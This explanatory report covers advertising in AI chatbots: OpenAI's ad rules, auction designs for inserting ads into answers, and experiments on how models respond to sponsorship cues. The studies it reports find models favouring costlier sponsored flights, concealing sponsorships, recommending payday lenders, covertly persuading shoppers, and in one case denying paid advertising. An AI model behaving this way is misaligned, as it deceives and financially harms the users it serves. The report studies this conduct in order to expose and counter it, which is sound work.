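Follow-up questions are harder to separate from advertising. After answering the question about muscle, ChatGPT could offer to explain how muscles grow or to plan a week of high-protein meals. Both offers are reasonable, but the second gives a meal-kit company a better opportunity to advertise. If OpenAI considered ad revenue when choosing between two versions of the model, it could end up choosing the one that more often turns conversations towards things to buy, even if no advertiser influenced an answer and no answer contained an ad.

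OpenAI also says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. This promise is broader than keeping advertisers away from the model, since it would also rule out choosing a version of the model because it earns more from ads. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that users cannot check whether OpenAI keeps this promise.

The option to ask ChatGPT about an advertised product gives the ad a more direct role, because the advertiser has paid to make its product the subject of the answer. The answer can be accurate and may even advise against buying, but it may never mention a cheaper competitor.

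Paid content can also reach an assistant from outside the company that runs it. Many assistants use external tools, such as flight searches, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that provide such tools and found that few return ads. The server's operator usually inserts these ads, mainly as links that earn a commission. None of the ads had all five kinds of disclosure the study checked for, which included a sponsored label and the advertiser's identity. An assistant that receives an unlabelled commission link may pass it on as an ordinary recommendation, even if the company that runs the assistant has sold no ads.

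## What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Even if a developer keeps ads out of its own assistant's answers, as OpenAI promises to do, a travel site that uses the same model can have it promote sponsors. The site writes its own system prompt, which can include a sponsorship cue, an instruction to favour products from companies that pay the site. In tests published in 2026, most models often followed such cues, even when the sponsored product cost the user about twice as much.

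### How payment can enter an answer

A sponsorship cue takes one or two sentences naming the operator's sponsors.

Researchers have also designed auctions for ad space inside an answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that leaves the model's own sentences unchanged. Advertisers submit finished ads in advance and bid on "genres", which are broad categories such as hotels or airlines. The model writes an answer without ads, and ads could go in any of the gaps between paragraphs. For each gap, the platform estimates the probability that the reader is interested in each genre. It multiplies each advertiser's bid on a genre by that probability, then adds up the results across genres to get the gap's value to that advertiser.

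Suppose a user asks for help with a trip to New York, and the platform inserts two ads into the answer. After the paragraph on flights, the platform estimates an 80% chance that the user is interested in airlines and a 20% chance for hotels. After the paragraph on hotels, the estimates are 10% for airlines and 90% for hotels.

| Advertiser | Bid per view | Value after the flights paragraph | Value after the hotels paragraph |
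|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 10 cents for airlines | 8.0 cents | 1.0 cent |
| Hotel chain | 6 cents for hotels | 1.2 cents | 5.4 cents |
| Booking site | 5 cents for either | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |

In this Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, the platform chooses the arrangement with the highest total value (13.4 cents), which puts the airline's ad after the flights paragraph and the hotel chain's after the hotels paragraph. Each winner then pays the value that the other advertisers lose because of it. If either winner dropped out, the booking site would take its place and gain 5 cents, so each winner pays 5 cents. Advertisers have little reason to misstate their bids, because a winner's own bid does not set its price.

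Xu and colleagues say their auction maximises "social welfare", but they count only the gains to advertisers and the platform. The auction takes users into account only through how well the ads match the surrounding text, and the platform must insert a fixed number of ads even when none is useful. In the researchers' April 2025 survey of 48 people, 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable.

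*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) adds a quality test. An ad is eligible only if its value to the advertiser, multiplied by its relevance, reaches a threshold set by the worth of the unsponsored content. If the threshold is 2, an ad with a relevance of 0.5 needs a value of at least 4, and one with a relevance of 0.1 needs a value of at least 20. The rule keeps out many poor ads, but a barely relevant ad can still qualify if it is valuable enough to the advertiser.

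Another proposal, *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), would let advertisers pay to change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. Stronger changes make a brand more prominent in the answer. The auction discourages changes that make the answer much worse. An auditor who read the system prompt would not see any sign of the sponsor.

All of these auctions are proposals. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no company that had publicly documented an auction for text inside answers (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026).

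Payment can also influence an AI agent through the external tools it uses to search and shop. Few of these tools return ads, but *Ads for Agents* found that only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label. About 65% of the ad links hid their destination. Adding "buy" and "online" to a query substantially changed which ads the tools returned, but not how each tool disclosed them. The study also cites experiments in which sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording changed which products and tools agents chose. A tool can therefore bias an agent's recommendation even if the agent's system prompt contains nothing about sponsors.

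### The flight-booking tests

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models respond to sponsorship cues. Drawing on linguistics and advertising regulation, they examined seven ways in which a model can put the company ahead of the user:

- recommending an expensive sponsored product over a cheaper equivalent;
- bringing up a sponsored product when the user has asked to buy another;
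- presenting the sponsored product as better without good reason;
- leaving out its price;
- leaving out the fact that it is sponsored;
- advertising a service for a task that the model can do itself;
- recommending a harmful sponsored product.

In the main test, the model was a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines, which the researchers chose at random. When a user asked for help getting to Mumbai, the model could offer two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. The researchers varied whether the user's job and circumstances suggested wealth or poverty, and whether the model reasoned before answering. They ran 100 trials for each combination.

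In the first version of the study, from April 2026, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The sponsored flight costs $750 more than the other flight at the midpoints of their price ranges. At that difference, 100 users who followed the assistant's advice would together overpay by about $62,000 with Grok and $21,000 with Claude.

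On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to richer users and 48.6% of the time to poorer ones. Reasoning widened this gap, raising the rate for richer users by 17.5 percentage points. The rate for poorer users fell by 9 points, which was within the margin of error. If the flights are otherwise equivalent, neither user gets anything for paying an extra $750, though the money matters less to a richer person.

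To separate the influence of the user's wealth from that of the company's commission, Wu and colleagues fitted this model to the recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂

Here c₁ is the price of the cheaper flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The α term measures the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor. A high β means that the recommendation depends strongly on how much of the user's wealth the extra cost would take, and a high γ means that it depends strongly on the company's commission. If the flights cost $600 and $1,200, the extra cost is 12% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but 0.3% for someone with $200,000.

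Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. On average, models still recommended the sponsored flight 21.4% of the time when the user could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time when the user could afford neither.

### Undisclosed sponsors and payday loans

The next experiment tested whether models would interrupt a purchase. The user asked to book the unsponsored flight, so the model had no need to mention the sponsored one. In two further tests, the system prompt contained instructions to promote study services to someone with a maths problem, or payday lenders to someone in financial trouble. Payday lenders offer expensive short-term loans that can trap borrowers in debt.

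The table gives results for four of the models. Except in the last column, ranges cover answers to richer and poorer users, with and without reasoning. Claude's range in the last column covers answers with and without reasoning. The second and third columns of figures count only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Presented it as better | Did not disclose the sponsorship | Advertised a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
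|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% | 47% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% | 0% | At least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% | 39% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

The study is inconsistent about how often Claude mentioned the sponsored flight. Its text gives 28% for poorer users and 50% for richer ones, well below the figures in the table.

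Wu and colleagues assigned sponsors at random, so a fair model would present the sponsored flight as better in at most half of its answers, and less often once it considered the price. Grok presented the sponsored flight as better almost every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, so a check for factual errors would not have detected the bias.

Across all the models, 21% of answers that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price, and 65% did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude was the least likely of the four to disclose it, but also the least likely to praise the flight. Not disclosing a sponsorship does more damage when the model also recommends the sponsor's product, as GPT-5.1 sometimes did.

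All ten models in the maths test solved the problem themselves, so none withheld help to send the user to a sponsor. The payday loan results are more worrying because every model except Claude suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, even though the system prompt limited promotion to cases where "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100% with little or no reasoning.

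### A replication with newer open models

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten models that anyone can download, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. As in the original study, another model classified the answers.

Their first attempt had three faults, each of which changed a result by tens of percentage points:

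- They limited the judge's output to 64 tokens, or short pieces of text. Judges that reasoned first ran out of space before giving a verdict, so the sponsored flight's rate came out at 4.7% instead of about 65%.
- Some models put their answers in a part of the output meant for reasoning. The researchers' program saved these answers as blank text.
- The judge could read the models' reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It took this as disclosure to the user, so the rate of undisclosed sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

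These faults were in the replication's code, not in the original study. They show how easily a company or regulator running a similar test could conclude that a biased assistant was safe.

After the researchers fixed the faults, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. The rates ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended it in 61% of trials and GPT-4o in 45%. All ten open models recommended it more often to richer users, as in the original study.

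The percentages depend heavily on which model judges the answers. For the same answers from the open models, GPT-4o put the rate at 47%, gpt-oss-120b at 65% and GPT-4o mini at 71%. The main finding holds with all three judges, but small differences between models tested in separate studies mean little.

Maier and colleagues also report that their estimate of α for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, nearly matches the original study's 0.86, but the two numbers probably aren't comparable. Their estimate is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%, while the original values all lie between 0 and 1 and appear to be probabilities. The original study gives Claude 4.5 Opus an α of zero, which in log-odds would mean a 50% chance of recommending the sponsor.

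The replication gives clearer evidence that the size of the commission has little effect on models' recommendations. Raising it from 1% to 20% changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by 78 to 80 points. With a 1% commission and a user who had $50,000, the model recommended the sponsored flight in 78% of trials. On a $1,350 ticket, the site would earn $13.50 from advice that cost the user about $750.

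Neither the 46.9% nor the 78% measures the effect of the cue alone, because Maier and colleagues did not run the test without a cue. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, warns that changing a price can also change what a model assumes about details it hasn't seen, so some models may have taken the higher fare as a sign of a better flight.

The models promoted payday lenders even more consistently than in the original study. The open models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials, and both OpenAI models did so in all 100 of theirs. GPT-4o rarely advertised in the less harmful setting, promoting a study service in only 4 of 100 maths trials.

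Maier and colleagues counted an answer as a promotion if it named one of the lenders or used a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned against borrowing. After reading 30 answers, they estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty answers are too few for such a precise estimate, because even if none of them was a warning, the true share of warnings could be about 10%. But removing a tenth of the 958 counted answers would still leave about 860 promotions in 1,000 trials.

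All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and the best-known ones have successors that may behave differently. But newer models do not necessarily favour sponsors less. The two Qwen models released in February and April 2026 had the highest rates in the replication, at 81% and 73%.

### What users can do

Maier and colleagues tested four short instructions that a user could add to the flight request. The table shows how often models still recommended the sponsored flight.

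| Instruction from the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last instruction nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations, but the table may have contributed less than the paper's title suggests. The instruction also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and with the open models, that request worked nearly as well on its own. Asking only for a table might therefore be less effective.

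Changing the user's message reduced sponsored recommendations more than changing the system prompt did. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interest, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. Users can therefore partly protect themselves if they suspect a bias and know what to ask for.

Asking for the cheapest option works for two similar flights, but it is less useful for choosing a laptop or an insurance policy, where quality varies. The model also had information about both flights. If an operator or an external tool left out the cheaper flight, the model could produce a neutral table of the remaining flights.

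An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks. Suppose a sponsored laptop is light and a competitor's has a much longer battery life. If the assistant asks about weight but not battery life, it can honestly recommend the sponsored laptop as the best match for the user's answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated this with pairs of products that differed in three features. A mild incentive to favour the sponsor had no effect, but an explicit instruction not to ask about the competitor's important feature led to worse choices for the simulated users. The users' preferences were invented, so the study can't show how much real shoppers would lose. But the result suggests that a model may ignore a mild commercial incentive and still follow a direct instruction to leave something out.

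### Whether obedience to the operator is a failure

In one sense, the models in the flight tests did their job, because they favoured the travel site's partners as instructed. Shops may also display some brands more prominently than others, and businesses could hardly use a model that ignored their instructions. On this view, the site is responsible for the user's loss because it wrote the instruction.

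Wu and colleagues partly agree, arguing that websites should be held accountable as well as developers, since operators can steer most models towards users' interests. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) also presents assistants as advisers to buyers unless a company gives them another role. Its evidence includes the first replies to 279 requests for buying advice in older conversations with GPT models. Of these replies, 63 contained recommendation phrases, but none contained a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo".

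This is weak evidence that assistants without a cue favour buyers. A model can steer someone towards a product without a phrase like "add to cart", and Tannenbaum did not check whether the advice was good. In 2026, GPT-5.4 used such phrases in about 10% of its answers to prompts that mentioned buying or booking, but in none of its answers to requests for a recommendation, which suggests that the wording partly depends on what the user asked for. Tannenbaum's company also has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent that would benefit from his conclusion that shops need specialised agents.

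Tannenbaum also gave GPT-5-nano the role of either a general assistant or a responsible sales representative in five invented scenarios. The sales version proposed a next step, such as a trial or a reservation, in all five, compared with two for the general version. Each version clearly recommended the right product in three. The sales version offered actions it had no tools to carry out in four scenarios, compared with two for the general version. It also recommended a 24-month contract to a buyer who thought they might outgrow an office within six months, although its instructions told it to recommend a suitable product. Five scenarios are too few to give reliable rates, but the contract is a clear example of a model giving worse advice while trying to make a sale.

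Some results in the study by Wu and colleagues are also hard to explain as obedience. The payday loan instruction applied only when a loan was necessary for the user's benefit, and Claude almost never suggested one under the same instruction. When told in another test to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A model can also favour a sponsor and still disclose the sponsorship.

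Developers' published rules do not clearly settle whether a model may favour a sponsor. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes OpenAI's rule that an assistant must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by leaving out relevant facts, and Anthropic's wish that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users. A travel site's agenda belongs to neither the model nor its developer, so a developer could claim to follow either statement while its model favoured the site's sponsors.

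A fiduciary duty, the kind of legal duty that trustees owe, would set a stricter standard. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies it to developers of AI assistants. The duty of loyalty would forbid a developer from putting its own interests or a third party's ahead of the user's. Whether a developer owes a fiduciary duty depends on what it has undertaken to do. An assistant built for companionship or sensitive advice invites more reliance than a tool someone uses once, so the case for the duty is stronger for an assistant that advises people about debt than for one that books flights.

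How far users should trust a model's recommendation depends on whose agent the model is. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests loyalty to the "principal", the person who delegates a task and gives the agent private information. In one scenario, a woman selling a car for $15,000 tells her agent that she would accept $12,000, and the agent fails her if it reveals this to the buyer. In the flight test, the user delegates the task but the travel site provides the private instructions. If the model is the site's agent, the user is like the car buyer and should treat its recommendation as a sales pitch. Most users would have had no reason to treat it that way, because the models disclosed the sponsorship in only about a third of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

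## Whether people notice commercial steering and act on it

The flight tests measured what models recommend, but a bad recommendation costs users money only if they follow it. In experiments where people chose books, most participants picked sponsored titles when a chatbot pushed them, and few noticed the bias. When the chatbot listed sponsored titles first without pushing them, the order had little effect.

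### The e-book experiments

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. The researchers preregistered their predictions and planned analysis for both. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. The researchers' program randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and someone choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

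Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search placement: a search page listed sponsored books first, without a label.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Persuasion: the chatbot wrote its own descriptions, under instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never mention the sponsorship.
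- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label marked them.
- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had to persuade people without arousing suspicion, for instance by keeping its descriptions of all the books similar in length.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. They could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

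| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after the reveal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

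Replacing the search page with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first did not significantly change the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book. The share rose by 4.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −3.9 to 12.7, so a moderate effect remains possible. When the chatbot also argued for the sponsored books, the share rose by another 34.4 points.

The labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers resemble placement more than persuasion, because the advertiser does not control what the assistant writes. They are also easier to ignore than the sponsored books in the chat placement version, which had no label and came first among the chatbot's own recommendations. However, OpenAI matches ads to conversations, while the sponsored books were chosen at random, and a well-matched ad may sell more. The 61.2% is therefore not an estimate of the effect ChatGPT's current ads can have.

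Persuasion is closer to what a shop could do by writing a sponsorship cue into its system prompt, although this experiment's instructions were much more forceful than the cue in the flight tests. OpenAI's business-sponsored agents could come close to labelled persuasion if advertisers instruct them to sell.

The chatbots persuaded people partly by making the alternatives look worse. They attached caveats to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Caveats and perfunctory descriptions of the other books best predicted that a person would choose the sponsored book. Lavish praise for the sponsored book did not predict this, perhaps because almost every conversation contained it. These findings are associations, since the models chose their own techniques in each conversation. Demonstrably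 false claims were rare, so fact-checking would have missed most of the steering here too.

### How many people noticed

The detection score measures what share of the books a participant named as favoured were sponsored. Someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%, and someone who noticed no bias scored zero. The average under persuasion was 17.9%, mainly because most people noticed no bias. Among the 22.3% who did, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored.

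The label and warning raised the detection score to 35.1%, which still seems low given that the researchers had told participants what to expect. The wording of the question may explain part of this. Participants reported whether they had noticed "any bias", and a person can see a "Sponsored" label without thinking the recommendations are biased. Some of the 60% who reported no bias in this version may therefore have seen the label.

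These results give a rough idea of d, the share of users who notice worse advice. In the earlier commission example, honest advice pays only if λd is above 0.8. If 22.3% of users notice, honest advice pays only if the company earns more than about $3.60 in future revenue for each dollar of benefit to users (λ). If the company conceals its persuasion and 14.6% notice, that threshold rises to about $5.50. The true thresholds may be higher, because someone who notices a bias may not realise that another product would have been better.

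Concealment reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%, though this was still well above the 26.8% for chat placement. A company worried about journalists or regulators might accept fewer sales in return for a lower risk of exposure.

Satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the steering either. Participants rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral chatbot and the openly pushy one, and 3.85 with the search page. Participants in all five versions were about equally confident that their book suited them.

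### Whether people ended up with worse books

Between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book instead of taking $1, and no difference between versions was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine interest in the sponsored books, because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money. That is a reasonable interpretation, but participants had not yet read the books, so the choice measures how much they expected to enjoy a book that a chatbot had just praised.

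After the reveal, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions. The drop is small as a share of all participants, but only those who had kept their book could give it up. In the unlabelled persuasion version, about one in six of them (26 of roughly 152) switched to the cash, while five people switched from the cash to the book. With search placement, 10 of about 133 gave up their book.

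The experiment is a mild test of harm because participants had little to lose. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to their book, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2. Someone who values the sponsored book at $1.10 but would have valued their ideal choice at $1.50 would keep either book over $1, so the test would not record their 40-cent loss. The catalogue also limited how bad a sponsored choice could be, because it contained only titles from readers' lists of the best books of recent years.

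Participants also didn't pay for their books, whereas the sponsored flight in the earlier tests cost about $750 more than the alternative. People might resist a chatbot's advice more when they can see that following it is expensive. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cautions that choosing a sponsored product doesn't show how much a person benefits from it. Salvi and colleagues could not deliver the books and paid participants the retail price instead, so they could not find out whether people enjoyed what they had chosen.

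### Ads woven into ordinary answers

People may expect some salesmanship when they ask for a book recommendation, but they have less reason to expect it when they ask for help with a cover letter. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked products into answers of all kinds. The system inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic and prompted the model to mention it subtly.

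The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They used it for three set tasks (such as planning meals), one task of their own, and a few minutes of free conversation. One group's chatbot had no ads, another's had unlabelled ads, and a third's had ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Half of each group used GPT-3.5 and half used GPT-4o, so each of the six combinations had about 30 people.

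Before the researchers mentioned advertising, participants rated GPT-4o with unlabelled ads highest for helpfulness, credibility and relevance, above GPT-4o without ads. Some participants mistook the advertisers' links for references to sources. GPT-4o's ratings were lower when the ads were labelled, but still above the ad-free version's for helpfulness and credibility. The groups were small, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

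Once the researchers asked about advertising, many participants described ads inside answers as manipulative, intrusive and a reason to trust the chatbot less. The researchers did not collect the ratings again, so the study cannot show how far any one person's opinion of the chatbot fell. Still, the contrast between the original ratings and these comments suggests that a company could get good ratings for a practice its users would reject if they knew about it.

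Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said that LinkedIn Learning was a trustworthy brand and that its appearance raised no concerns. Only 51.7% of those shown the "Sponsored" link noticed it, and at most four people clicked it. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads, and most wanted it to remove the ads. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

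Users could not easily have detected the ads by noticing a general decline in quality. On six tests of reading, knowledge, mathematics and coding, the advertising instructions lowered GPT-4o mini's score by at most 2.6 percentage points, and its score rose slightly on two of the tests.

Where readers prefer an ad to appear depends on whether it is labeled. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same ad at four points in each of 258 chatbot answers and had people compare the versions in pairs. The table shows how strongly readers preferred each position. The scores in each column add up to 1, so a score of 0.25 for every position would mean no preference.

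| Position of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

When the ad was labelled, people also thought they would be most likely to click on it if it came after the answer. OpenAI uses this layout in ChatGPT, and it suits both readers and advertisers better than the alternatives in this test. When the ad was unlabelled, readers preferred it late in the answer itself. They were choosing text that flows well, but people have trouble recognising ads in this format. A company that chose its ad format by asking readers what they liked could therefore make its ads harder to notice.

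Ai and colleagues did not offer readers an answer without an ad or have them compare labelled ads with unlabelled ones, so the results don't measure how welcome ads are. Eight AI models that judged the same pairs of answers were poor substitutes for human readers. Even the most consistent model changed about a quarter of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

### Software that looks for ads

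If people miss ads inside answers, a program might find them. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, using answers that AI search engines had written from web pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They trained seven detectors on a public collection of 44,727 answers, 13,996 of which contained ads that language models had inserted. To imitate advertisers trying to avoid detection, they then had older and newer models write overt or covert ads that appealed to reason or emotion.

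The best detector, which labels each word or part of a word, found 99.8% of the ads in the original style and 98.9% of the covert, factual ads from newer models, which were among the hardest to detect. A random forest, a much lighter kind of program that could easily run on a phone, found 91.4% of the first group but only 43.0% of the second.

False alarms matter as much as missed ads, because most answers may contain no hidden advertising. The precision figures imply that the random forest wrongly flagged about 5% of the answers without ads, and the best detector about 0.2%. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 answers contain a covert ad:

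- The random forest finds 13 of them and wrongly flags about 50 other answers, so most of its warnings are wrong.
- The best detector finds nearly all 30 and wrongly flags about two.

These results are encouraging for detecting ads added to a finished answer. They apply less well to the steering in the e-book experiments, where a model could favour a sponsor by describing a competitor in two flat sentences. A detector also cannot tell from the text whether anyone paid for a recommendation, because an unpaid one may use exactly the same words. To find out, an auditor would need the system prompt, the payment records or answers from the same assistant without sponsors.

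### Why labels do little, and what else could work

In the e-book experiments, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and label together, a difference that was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, because the margin of error runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, and the researchers tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, on a separate group of people. But even a 15-point reduction would have left 46% choosing a sponsored book.

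Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned from the label that a book was sponsored, but that it didn't help them recognise the chatbot's descriptions as a sales pitch. The chatbot used almost the same techniques with the label as without it, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. When the researchers later explained the steering, people who had seen labels throughout gave up their books about as often as people who had seen none, so the explanation apparently gave them information that the label had not.

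Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings about flattery, which had a similar weakness. The warnings made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but users felt just as understood by it.

More specific disclosure can work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent label saying the content came from an AI, similar to the notice EU law has required since 2 August 2026. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

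| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label gave people little new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. The instructions were new to them and halved the chatbot's influence. People who saw the instructions argued back more and did not end the conversation sooner.

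A shopping assistant could carry an equivalent notice, such as "This site earns a commission from three airlines and has told the assistant to recommend them first." None of these studies tested how such a notice affects purchases. People may respond differently when choosing a flight, and may stop reading a notice they see every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that a disclosure's honesty depends on the company that writes it, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Companies have a reason not to disclose this voluntarily, because participants who saw the instructions favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

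Users who suspect a bias can ask for a neutral comparison, as in the tests by Maier and colleagues, but this does not help the majority who notice nothing. Tang and colleagues suggest that assistants highlight the sponsored parts of an answer and let people control ads by typing a request, as many of their participants tried to do. Typed requests would suit how people use chatbots, provided the assistant answers truthfully when someone asks whether a company has paid.

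Salvi and colleagues instead propose separating recommendations from commercial goals, auditing system prompts and limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use. This would protect people who never read a label. In their slides for *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang and colleagues also call for rules on advertising in high-stakes settings such as health, where following a sponsored suggestion could do much more harm than it would when buying a book.

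## Health conversations in advertising-funded assistants

When OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT, it kept them away from conversations about health. It has since relaxed that rule, and American hospitals, insurers and sellers of supplements and medical tests can now apply to advertise.

More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026). The company's January figure was 230 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), also from January, reports that over 40 million people ask about healthcare every day. These are the company's own counts, and they include people planning a healthier routine as well as people with a worrying test result. In May, an independent survey of 2,480 adults by KFF (2026), an American health research organisation,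 found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

Someone with chest pain or a new lump may be frightened, willing to pay for reassurance, and poorly placed to judge the answer. In KFF's poll, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. Following the advice may not reveal whether it was good. A tired person who takes a supplement and feels better two weeks later may credit the supplement, even if they would have recovered anyway. In the earlier commission example, honest advice pays only if enough users notice bad advice, and probably few users notice it in health conversations.

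Some people ask a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 5,500 American adults. Of those who had recently used AI for health information, 14% said they were unable to pay for a visit, and 27% said they did not want to pay. Free access is especially valuable to these people, but they are unlikely to pay $20 a month to avoid ads. When OpenAI launched its health feature in July, free users got a weaker model than paying users.

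Patients are also worth a lot to sellers. Suppose a hospital makes $5,000 from each new heart patient and gains one from every 500 clicks on its ad. It can pay up to $10 a click. A meal-kit company that makes $60 from each new customer and gains one from every 30 clicks can pay only $2. Hospitals have started to buy ads in ChatGPT. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) describes a service that runs these campaigns for American hospital groups, beginning with a cardiology campaign for an academic medical centre.

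### How OpenAI's rules changed in 2026

OpenAI has separate rules for which conversations can carry ads and which companies can buy them. Both changed during the year:

- **9 February:** OpenAI said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It also said that it would expand as its safeguards matured.
- **April:** OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical advice, but kept the block on sensitive conversations.
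- **July:** OpenAI set out the kinds of health company that it might approve in the United States, case by case. The list includes supplements, medical tests, health insurance, hospitals and urgent care, dental and vision services, and some cosmetic procedures.
- **20 November:** OpenAI described the excluded conversations in more detail. They include those about a "sensitive health condition" of the user, a family member or a close friend, significant mental distress, and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

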